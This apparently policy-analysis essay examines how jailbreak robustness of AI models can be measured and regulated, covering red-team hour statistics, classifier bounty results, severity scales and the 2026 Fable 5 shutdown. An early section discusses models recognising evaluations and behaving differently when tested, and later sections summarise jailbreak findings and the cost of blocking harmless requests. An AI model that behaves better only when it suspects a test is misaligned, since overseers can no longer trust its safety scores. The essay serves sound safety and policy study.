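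The choice of questions can bias a test even when the questions are secret. Wohnig and colleagues give the example of two models that each solve half of all tasks. If the test contains only tasks that the first model solves and the second fails, the first will look much better. A collection of successful jailbreaks can be biased in the same way. If most of them come from contestants who attacked one company's model, that model will do badly on the collection, and a rival with just as many weaknesses elsewhere will look safe. A tester can reduce this bias by collecting similar numbers of attacks against each model, or by leaving out the attacks that contestants developed against the model under test.

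### Models that recognise tests

Recent models often notice that they may be in a test. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends). If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves with real users.

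The 96% comes from a different kind of test, and a model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on it, so the figure doesn't by itself show that jailbreak scores are distorted. Suspicion of being tested could also push a jailbreak score in either direction. A model might refuse more carefully because it expects someone to grade the answer, or it might help with a harmful request because it thinks nobody will use the information. The second response would make the model look more dangerous than it is.

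Anthropic has published a measure more closely tied to behaviour. It examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated tests and had an AI judge look for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice. The judge found such signs in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether to trust the safety results less, or by how much.

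For jailbreaks, a tester could measure the effect of test recognition fairly directly by using the same harmful requests and attacks in two settings. Keeping them the same matters because otherwise one test might be harder than the other. One setting would look like a standard benchmark, and the other like ordinary use of the product, with realistic files and earlier conversation. If the success rates were the same, recognition would matter little for that test. If the model refused much more often in the benchmark setting, the tester should report the result from the realistic setting.

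Whether a model recognizes a test should also matter less for some safeguards than for others. A separate classifier that blocks dangerous answers doesn't depend on the main model refusing, although recognition could change the answers that the classifier checks. Recognition is a bigger problem for refusal training and for tests that use well-known public prompts, which may have appeared many times in the model's training data. Replacing those prompts regularly would help with both leaks and recognition, but the new ones would also have to resemble real users' requests.

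## Can adaptive testing give results steady enough for a rule?

Under a legal rule, two models that are equally hard to jailbreak should both pass or both fail, whoever tests them. An adaptive test can't guarantee this, because one team may quickly find a jailbreak that another would miss even with far more time. The result depends on the testers' skill, how much time and access they have, and when they stop.

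### What 3,000 hours without a jailbreak can show

Developers often report how long testers searched without finding a universal jailbreak. A regulator can turn that figure into a limit by assuming that jailbreaks turn up at a constant rate. The rule of thumb for attacks that all failed then works for hours too:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ hours tested, if the testers found nothing

After 3,000 hours of testing without a jailbreak, the regulator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about one per 1,000 hours. But if a popular model's many attackers spend 100,000 hours between them, they could still find up to about 100 jailbreaks. To bring that limit down to one, testers would have to search for 300,000 hours and find nothing, which would cost $90 million at $300 an hour.

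The figure of 100 could be too high or too low, because the calculation assumes that attackers are as skilled as the testers. Most are probably less skilled, which would make 100 an overestimate, but a few may be more skilled. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounty programme in which nobody found a universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's classifier systems. Experts outside the programme did find some, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

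The calculation also assumes that everyone works independently. Testers who try the same ideas test fewer attacks than they would in the same hours of independent work, so the true rate may be above the limit. Attackers repeat each other's ideas too, which would mean fewer than 100 different jailbreaks. But this does little to reduce the risk, because anyone can use a jailbreak once it is posted online.

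The system has to stay the same as well. If the developer repairs each jailbreak as it appears, later attackers will find fewer, and 100 is too high. It is too low if an update introduces a new vulnerability or attackers invent better techniques.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Two tests in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) are evidence against a constant rate. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so Anthropic built a lighter version and invited the public to spend a week trying to get detailed answers from it to eight questions about chemical weapons.

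In that week 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic ruled that one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The 3,700 hours cover the whole week, so they overstate the time to the first success. If people worked at an even pace, they had spent about 2,600 hours by the end of the fifth day.

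If participants had made attempts at an even pace, with a constant chance of success, the probability that all four successes would fall in the last two of the seven days would be (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. The participants may have learned during the test, and the prizes may have helped, since Anthropic announced them only on the third day. Either way, the early results made the system look stronger than it was.

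How testing hours are divided among testers matters. The prototype's testers averaged about 16 hours each. Cunningham and colleagues report that the only universal jailbreak for one later system took 100 hours to find. A thousand people testing for three hours each would total 3,000 hours, but they might reveal nothing about an attacker who keeps going for two weeks.

A single success also gives a very imprecise estimate of the underlying rate. One jailbreak in 3,700 hours is consistent, at the 95% level, with anything from one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

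### Times measured since then

Cunningham and colleagues compare four generations of Anthropic's classifiers. Red-teamers again had eight target questions, this time on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got the model to answer at least six of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and as universal if it got the model to answer all eight.

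| System | High-risk breaks | Queries | Breaks per 100,000 queries | Time to a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 27 hours on average for four universal jailbreaks |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 100 hours for the one universal jailbreak |
| Cheap classifier first, stronger one second | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 33 hours on average for high-risk breaks |
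| Check of the model's internal activity first, classifier second | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 30 hours for the one high-risk break |

The choice of measure affects which of the two systems in the middle looks better. They had almost the same rate of breaks per query, but high-risk breaks took longer to find on average in the combined classifier, and the bounty programme found no universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system.

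The last system in the table, which Anthropic used to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5, had the lowest rate of breaks, but one break is weak evidence for a ranking. If it were no more robust than the oldest system, chance alone would still give it one or none of the 14 breaks found on the two systems about 15% of the time. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but by the formula above, the rate of universal jailbreaks could still be as high as about one per 580 hours.

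UK AISI has published the best-known times for jailbreaking several companies' models. Testers jailbroke one model in ten minutes and another in more than seven hours, but the comparison is not straightforward. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that the ten-minute test used an attack that was already public, while the tester had to develop a new one for the other model. If someone had then published the new attack, the next tester might also have needed only ten minutes to jailbreak the unchanged model.

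The time needed to find a jailbreak also depends on the testers' access. For tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of the model with some protections removed, unreleased prototypes, and the reasoning of its safety monitors. Criminals don't have this access, so times measured with it probably understate how long an equally skilled criminal would need. Davies, who works on these tests, calls time "a pretty rough metric" and said in December 2025 that the institute was working on better ones.

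UK AISI's newer figures appear in developers' documents. OpenAI reports that the institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request the company supplied, including in long agentic tasks. In June, UK AISI told Anthropic that the time and effort it spent testing Claude Fable 5 were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards, because the testing window was short and the team was still adapting its methods. By late October 2026, UK AISI had not listed a second edition of its trends report.

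These numbers can't support a common threshold. The six hours on GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards and the seven hours on another model's biology safeguards come from different tasks, and the institute warns against comparing the Fable 5 result with its tests of other models.

### Four ways to keep score

A regulator could base a rule on any of four measures, each of which needs certain things held constant:

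| Measure | What has to stay the same for a repeatable result |
|---|---|
| Hours to the first break | Testers' skill and access, the attacks they already know, and how they count an hour |
| Cost to a break | All of the above, plus a price list for labour and computing |
| Number of independent breaks | Total effort, and a rule for when two breaks count as one |
| Share of goals reached within a fixed budget | The goals, the budget, the access and the judge |

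Hours to the first break is the easiest measure to understand but the most affected by luck. If a team needs ten hours on average to jailbreak a model, and its chance of success stays constant over time, it will succeed within about an hour one time in ten and need more than 23 hours one time in ten. If a law set the minimum at ten hours, a model with a true average of 20 hours would fail 39% of the time, while one with an average of five would pass 14% of the time.

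Large differences are safer to act on than small ones. With one test each, two equally robust models would appear to differ at least tenfold in how long they last about 18% of the time, and at least fortyfold about 5% of the time. A rule could therefore separate models that last minutes from models that last days, but it shouldn't distinguish five hours from ten. Averaging over more tests reduces the error slowly, and ten independent teams would still leave a typical error of about 30%.

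A rule that measures effort in hours needs to define how to count them. Cunningham and colleagues give self-reported hours for some jailbreaks, and estimate the total effort on the newest system from logs of when testers sent queries. Such logs miss the time testers spend thinking away from the keyboard, and are a poor measure of effort when a program sends the queries.

Measuring the cost of an attack in dollars allows human and automated attacks to be compared. OpenAI reports spending more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that is about $1 million, the same as 3,500 hours of expert work at $300 an hour. But the result can depend on the prices used. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes for its 2025 challenge, while the participants' 3,700 hours would have cost $1.1 million at $300 an hour. The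 estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* avoid that problem because a program ran the search, though they cover only known techniques. Costs also fall as computing gets cheaper, so a model could drop below a legal minimum cost without becoming easier to attack.

Counting breaks uses more of the evidence than stopping at the first one. The typical error in the count is about 10% with 100 independent breaks and 50% with four, so the count is most precise for badly defended models, which a cheap fixed test would have identified anyway.

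Someone also has to decide what counts as a universal jailbreak. In the 2025 challenge, four people got all eight answers, but Anthropic ruled that two of these successes were not universal. It judged a third borderline, because the participant had fed the system parts of an answer and changed the method for some of the questions. The number of universal jailbreaks was therefore one or two, depending on the borderline case. A count should probably also give more weight to worse jailbreaks, but there is no agreed way to do so. Anthropic has drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company is working with others in the industry on a common rating system. Such a scale is hard to design. In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak can get the lowest score for discoverability either because it took months of specialist work or because a trusted reporter kept it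 secret, and a regulator who wants to know how well the safeguards held would need to tell these cases apart.

The share of goals reached within a fixed budget is the most promising basis for a rule. It gives a result even when nobody finds a universal jailbreak, and it records partial progress. In the 2025 challenge, 339 people got past the first question and only four got past the eighth. Those counts are more informative than the fact that someone eventually succeeded. An automated attacker makes the measure easier to repeat. With a limit of 400 turns per run, Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of cyber tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%.

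One universal jailbreak can raise the share of goals achieved from zero to nearly all, so a test with 50 goals may be no steadier than a test with one. The score also depends on the attacker's budget. If the budget is too small, every well-defended model will score zero. An automated attacker is an AI agent, and UK AISI has found that raising an agent's computing budget changes its measured ability.

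A regulator could reduce the effect of changing testers by including a reference model in every round, as MLCommons does with its fixed benchmark. If a new team reaches twice as many goals on the reference model as the previous team did, the regulator would need to adjust the new team's results on other models accordingly. The reference model's developer would have to keep the model and its classifiers available unchanged. The adjustment would be rough, because a team may be unusually good at attacking one kind of safeguard.

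The stopping point should be set before testing starts. Otherwise a developer could end testing after a week with few successful jailbreaks, or a red team paid by the hour could continue after it had learned what it needed. For automated evaluations, UK AISI has released a tool that keeps testing where the results are uncertain and stops once they are precise enough. Human red teams could do something similar with a fixed minimum number of hours and a written rule for adding more.

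### Would another team agree?

Researchers have compared judges far more often than they have compared red teams. Judges can disagree badly, as the panel in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* did. By contrast, Anthropic estimates that rerunning the judge in its 2025 challenge would have changed only 0.26% of all results, even though the judge refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for one question. The judge could compare submissions with a reference answer from an unprotected model, and participants could submit again, but neither fact shows that a different judge would have given the same verdicts.

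Most of the evidence on red teams comes from teams that worked under different conditions. UK AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, while about 1,000 hours of work in a public bounty on very similar safeguards produced no universal jailbreak. The two teams had different goals, and, as Anthropic acknowledges, the bounty's participants couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. So the results don't contradict each other, but nobody could have predicted one from the other.

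A proper study of agreement would give several red teams the same unchanged system, goals, access and hours, and keep them from talking to each other. It would repeat this on a range of models and check whether the teams ranked them in the same order. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours on Fable 5.1. If three teams each spent that long on each of ten models, the study would cost about $670,000 at $300 an hour. That is small compared with the damage done by wrongly keeping a frontier model off the market or wrongly allowing one onto it.

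### Penetration tests of banks

Financial regulators have used adversarial tests for years without needing repeatable results. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms that the authorities select to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years. Specialists work out who is likely to attack the firm and how. A red team then imitates those attackers against the firm's live systems for at least 12 weeks, and only a few people at the firm know about the test.

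DORA sets no pass mark. After the test, the firm sends the authorities a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses. The authorities then confirm in writing that the firm carried out the test as the law requires, but this confirmation doesn't cover how secure the firm is.

This makes differences between red teams much less unfair. Two equally secure banks may get different lists of weaknesses, but each has to fix only what its own testers found, and neither loses its licence because its testers were better. A weak team could still miss weaknesses, so the rules cover the testers' qualifications, the scope and the minimum length of the test. Testers who get stuck can also receive a "leg-up", such as a login, so that they can test the inner defences even if the outer ones hold. OpenAI similarly switched off some protections so that UK AISI could test others.

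The precedent fits jailbreaks imperfectly. A bank can often fix a weakness completely, for instance by updating a server, but a developer may block one version of a jailbreak while the underlying technique still works. The payment card industry's security standard requires a repeat test to check that repairs worked. After UK AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, OpenAI tried to arrange a repeat test, but a configuration error in the version it supplied kept the institute from verifying the final safeguards. DORA also applies its tests to firms that are already operating, so it offers little guidance on whether a new product should go on sale with a known weakness.

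Some adversarial tests have a pass mark. The American testing company UL gives a safe its TL-30 rating if testers with a specified range of tools can't get in within 30 minutes, counting only the time they spend attacking it. This works because one organisation runs the test and the tools change slowly. Jailbreaks differ more fundamentally because they can be copied. An attacker may need only 30 seconds to reuse one that took 30 hours to find, while a burglar who has opened one TL-30 safe still needs time and tools to open the next.

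A strict pass mark makes most sense for jailbreaks that a second tester can repeat. OpenAI already reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing on new models to check that its safeguards still block them. A law could require every developer to do this and to hold back any model that fails, since two competent testers using the same prompts should get nearly the same result. For jailbreaks that nobody has found yet, the law could specify how thoroughly qualified people must search, as DORA does, without setting how long the model must withstand attack.

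## What should follow when a jailbreak is found?

However long testers search before a release, other people will find jailbreaks once the model has customers. The developer can then repair the safeguards, warn the government or, most drastically, take the model offline. In June 2026, one disputed finding led its developer to take Claude Fable 5 offline worldwide for nearly three weeks.

### Release, report and shutdown

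Like their 5.1 successors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the less restricted Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend software under Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for everyone, so in the month before launch Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private companies and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards.

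Both models came out on 9 June. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had got past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information that could help in a cyberattack. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

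It isn't clear who started these conversations. A Politico source cited in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps the details private. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials, but doesn't name them.

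On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

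The order's legal basis was thin. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog identifies it as an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department has sent such letters fairly regularly about semiconductor exports to China. It is unsettled whether a chatbot's reply to someone abroad counts as an export, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

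Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On 19 June President Trump said that he didn't consider the company a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). A week later Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he believed appropriate safeguards were now in place. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

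### The government's case

Lutnick's letter described a danger but gave no evidence for it. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published in Dawn, says officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models.

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said publicly that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes Sacks accusing the company of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never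 have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

This is a reasonable complaint if the account is accurate. How a developer handles one report is evidence of how it will handle a more serious one later. Officials also considered Mythos more dangerous than anything else on the market. One told Axios that any model at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that the government could harden its own defences. With such a model, it may be sensible to investigate before restoring access.

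The remedy didn't fit the problem well, though. Ninety minutes is enough time to switch a model off but hardly enough to repair it. An export control restricts only foreigners, but Americans can use a jailbreak too. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable 5 with the weakness still there. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose approved users already had looser safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 was a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from them.

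Officials probably had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection.

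Semafor reported a more alarming suspicion, that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would have been a strong reason to act fast. But Nolan notes that Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

### Anthropic's case

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

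Anthropic's later tests support its description of the vulnerabilities. Other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same ones. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic's argument also relies on the way it sets its classifiers. It sorts cyber requests into four categories:

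| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better check who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
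| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The blocked requests in the bottom two categories are what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company hopes to miss fewer dangerous requests by blocking some that are probably fine. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unlocks only requests within the margin, where the model's help is very unlikely to do harm. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones unlock requests beyond the margin. Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by 30 June as minor.

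The safety margin makes a simple count of jailbreaks misleading. If a developer widens its margin by blocking more harmless requests, there are more blocks to get around, and its model can appear to have more jailbreaks than a rival model that never blocked those requests. A rule that punished every bypass would give developers a reason to shrink the margin.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request (Fortune, 2026). She sided with Anthropic, telling Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report because the model had given the kind of help that defenders need. Her opinion carries some weight, though Anthropic chose her as the reviewer.

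Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned the discovery of vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. Its account of 30 June included the code but still described the behaviour as routine defensive work. Yet the company's own list puts exploit development in the high-risk category, which the classifiers should block. The code may have been trivial, as the results from weaker models suggest, but the safeguards still seem to have missed something they were meant to stop.

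The comparison with weaker models shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 would have found with the same technique in much harder code. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, though it describes no test on such code.

### One demonstration against thousands of hours of testing

The Amazon finding didn't contradict the main result of the earlier tests. Anthropic had claimed that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and had said at launch that it expected people to find narrow ones. A narrow jailbreak was therefore likely to turn up whether the safeguards were good or bad. The usual formula for updating a belief shows how little such a finding should count:

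new odds that the safeguards are weak = old odds × (chance of the finding if they are weak ÷ chance of the finding if they are strong)

Suppose an official thinks a model is equally likely to have weak or strong safeguards. If outsiders find a narrow jailbreak within days in 95% of weakly defended models and 80% of strongly defended ones, such a finding raises the probability of weak safeguards from 50% to only 54%. If they find a universal jailbreak that quickly in 60% of weakly defended models and 5% of strongly defended ones, discovering one raises the probability to 92%. These percentages are guesses, but a universal jailbreak found quickly is still stronger evidence of weak safeguards than a narrow one.

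The thousands of hours weren't decisive either, since UK AISI needed only hours to jailbreak single exchanges with Fable 5.

The two sides were also applying different standards. Anthropic wanted to know whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything new. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. Neither standard was in any law. Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed ten days before Lutnick's letter, deals with how well a model can hack and does not address safeguards. Anthropic wrote afterwards that governments had no agreed standard for when to act. A demonstration that took Amazon at most two days outweighed weeks of testing, and nobody could show whether this was right because there was no rule to apply.

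### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help to block the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, and that the rare answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says that researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. CAISI's reported view of the old safeguards is awkward for the Commerce Department, its parent department, although only Anthropic's account of that view is public.

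The 99% figure was measured against a known attack, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles new variations. Even against that attack, someone who made 70 independent attempts at a 99% block rate would have about an even chance of getting through at least once.

The repair also makes the classifier flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for this, so it is impossible to say whether the repair was worthwhile. If the classifier blocked one extra harmless request in 1,000, a programmer who made 200 requests a day would be blocked about once a working week, which would be a nuisance. If it blocked one extra in 20, this would happen ten times a day, and many programmers would probably switch to another model.

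Opus 4.8, which answers the requests that the new classifier blocks, found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same exploit code in Anthropic's tests. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new, the new classifier mostly changed which model answered them, and it also caused more false refusals for programmers. The classifier is much more valuable if the technique could also have unlocked abilities that only Fable 5 has. Whether it could is still unknown, and the case for the shutdown depends on the same question.

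### A scale for severity

Along with the repair, Anthropic proposed a way to rate jailbreaks and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. In July it published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (information only) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level should be several times as serious as the one below.

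The scorer rates a jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or help that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores zero.
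- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, no matter how broad or easy it is. The scorer can raise the calculated level, for example when no repair is likely soon or when the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, but can't lower it.

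0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, an older scale from a programme that pays for reports of AI flaws, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Breadth across vendors and models makes up 40% of the score, flexibility across subjects 30%, and the danger of the output 30%. Unlike Anthropic's scale, it has no separate comparison with existing tools. If a jailbreak produced dangerous answers on any subject but affected hardly any models, and the same answers were easy to get elsewhere, it would score about 6 on 0DIN's scale and zero on Anthropic's.

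The comparison makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw a model, because withdrawal only removes help that attackers can't get elsewhere. 0DIN's approach may suit a bounty programme better, since a technique that works on many companies' models is worth knowing about even if each answer adds little.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system, which grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The Forum's criteria correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four, so the industry seems to be settling on what to measure, though two scorers could still give the same jailbreak different grades.

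### Scoring the Amazon report

Applying Anthropic's draft to the Amazon report shows how much depends on the first criterion. The ratings below are an unofficial exercise, and neither Anthropic nor the government assigned them:

| Criterion | Evidence | Unofficial rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same exploit code | Zero |
| Breadth | Several vulnerabilities, with exploit code for one | Low or medium |
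| Ease of weaponization | A simple technique, but exploit code in only one case | Medium or high |
| Discoverability | Confidential on 11 June, public by the night of 12 June | Anywhere from zero to the maximum |

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, with no further scoring. Suspending a model over it would not be sensible, because a CJS-0 finding is informational only.

But almost all of the evidence for that zero comes from Anthropic. If a test on harder code had shown even a small gain, the other three criteria would have counted, and two of them could have been high. The finding might then have warranted an urgent fix.

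The discoverability score is particularly unstable. The draft gives a zero when a trusted reporter keeps the technique secret, as Amazon was doing on 11 June. It gives the maximum when a technique is so easy to find that it might as well be public, which was arguably also true of this technique that day. Anthropic settled the question on 12 June by outlining the technique in its public defence, which raised the finding's score on one of the company's own criteria.

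The suspicion about China would also have mattered here. An official with good evidence that a hostile group was using the jailbreak could have argued for raising the jailbreak's level, since the draft allows this when the score underestimates the real risk. Under a written scale, that official would at least have had to say that such evidence existed.

### Who decides what attackers already have?

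Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to illustrate how a jailbreak's severity can change over time. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

If a jailbreak's severity is measured against existing tools, and those include other companies' models, a jailbreak of Fable 5 becomes less severe as rivals release stronger models, even though Fable 5 hasn't changed. If ten releases each add a little to what attackers can do, every jailbreak may look minor compared with the model before it, while the total increase is large. A regulator could address this by also measuring the gain against the tools available on a fixed date, such as the start of the previous year.

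A jailbreak's severity rating also depends on whether the comparison includes what attackers can get by jailbreaking rivals' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the price of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 in July. If abilities that cheap count as already available, the worst-defended model lowers the severity rating of jailbreaks in every other model. That may describe the risk accurately, but it would reward an industry in which no company improved its defenses. Anthropic avoided this problem in June by saying that the other models had needed no bypass.

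How testers run the comparison can also change its result. Suppose Fable 5 reports five vulnerabilities, all real, and a weaker model reports 100, including the same five. Both models found the flaws, but someone using the weaker one must check 20 times as many leads. Anthropic's draft assigns a lower capability gain to a jailbroken model that produces many false leads. Testers should apply the same standard to the weaker models in the comparison and give them no hints about where the flaws are. Anthropic doesn't say how many false leads its comparison models produced or what help they had.

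A company that scores jailbreaks of its own models has a strong incentive to rate the capability gain as zero, since a zero there cancels the other ratings. The ban on lowering a score afterwards doesn't help if the first score was too lenient. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers already contest the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report, and decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many frontier developers before release, so researchers with fewer connections probably have an even harder time.

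An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum can reduce this bias but not remove it. All six of its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) would benefit from a scale on which few jailbreaks were rated critical. xAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak in FAR.AI's test, isn't a member.

Other companies can be biased in the opposite direction. Amazon sells its own AI models as well as investing in Anthropic, and a competitor can gain from an alarming report. There is no evidence that this was Amazon's motive. But a government that accepts a rival's severity rating without checking it takes the same kind of risk as one that accepts the developer's. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore publish enough about the comparison for another tester to repeat it, or share the details confidentially if they would help attackers. (Outside researchers also need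 somewhere to send their findings, which is a separate problem.)

### Notice, repair or suspension

A severity score alone doesn't determine what anyone has to do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of software scoring, where separate systems serve different purposes. CVSS measures a flaw's severity, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to use it, and SSVC helps an organisation decide how urgently to respond. Jailbreaks need the same separation between severity and response, because a severe jailbreak that the developer can repair in an hour may call for less drastic action than a moderate one that nobody can repair.

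Anthropic's commitments are clearest for the most severe jailbreaks, where it promises to begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks, which is very late to begin. For other significant jailbreaks, it promises to investigate quickly and notify the government, but doesn't say how quickly. It also doesn't say when it would take a model offline.

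The case for suspension can be written as a rough inequality. Let h be the extra harm expected for each day the jailbreak stays open, c the daily cost to legitimate users of losing the model, t the number of days a repair would take, and F the one-off cost of a sudden shutdown. Suspension is worthwhile if

(h − c) × t > F

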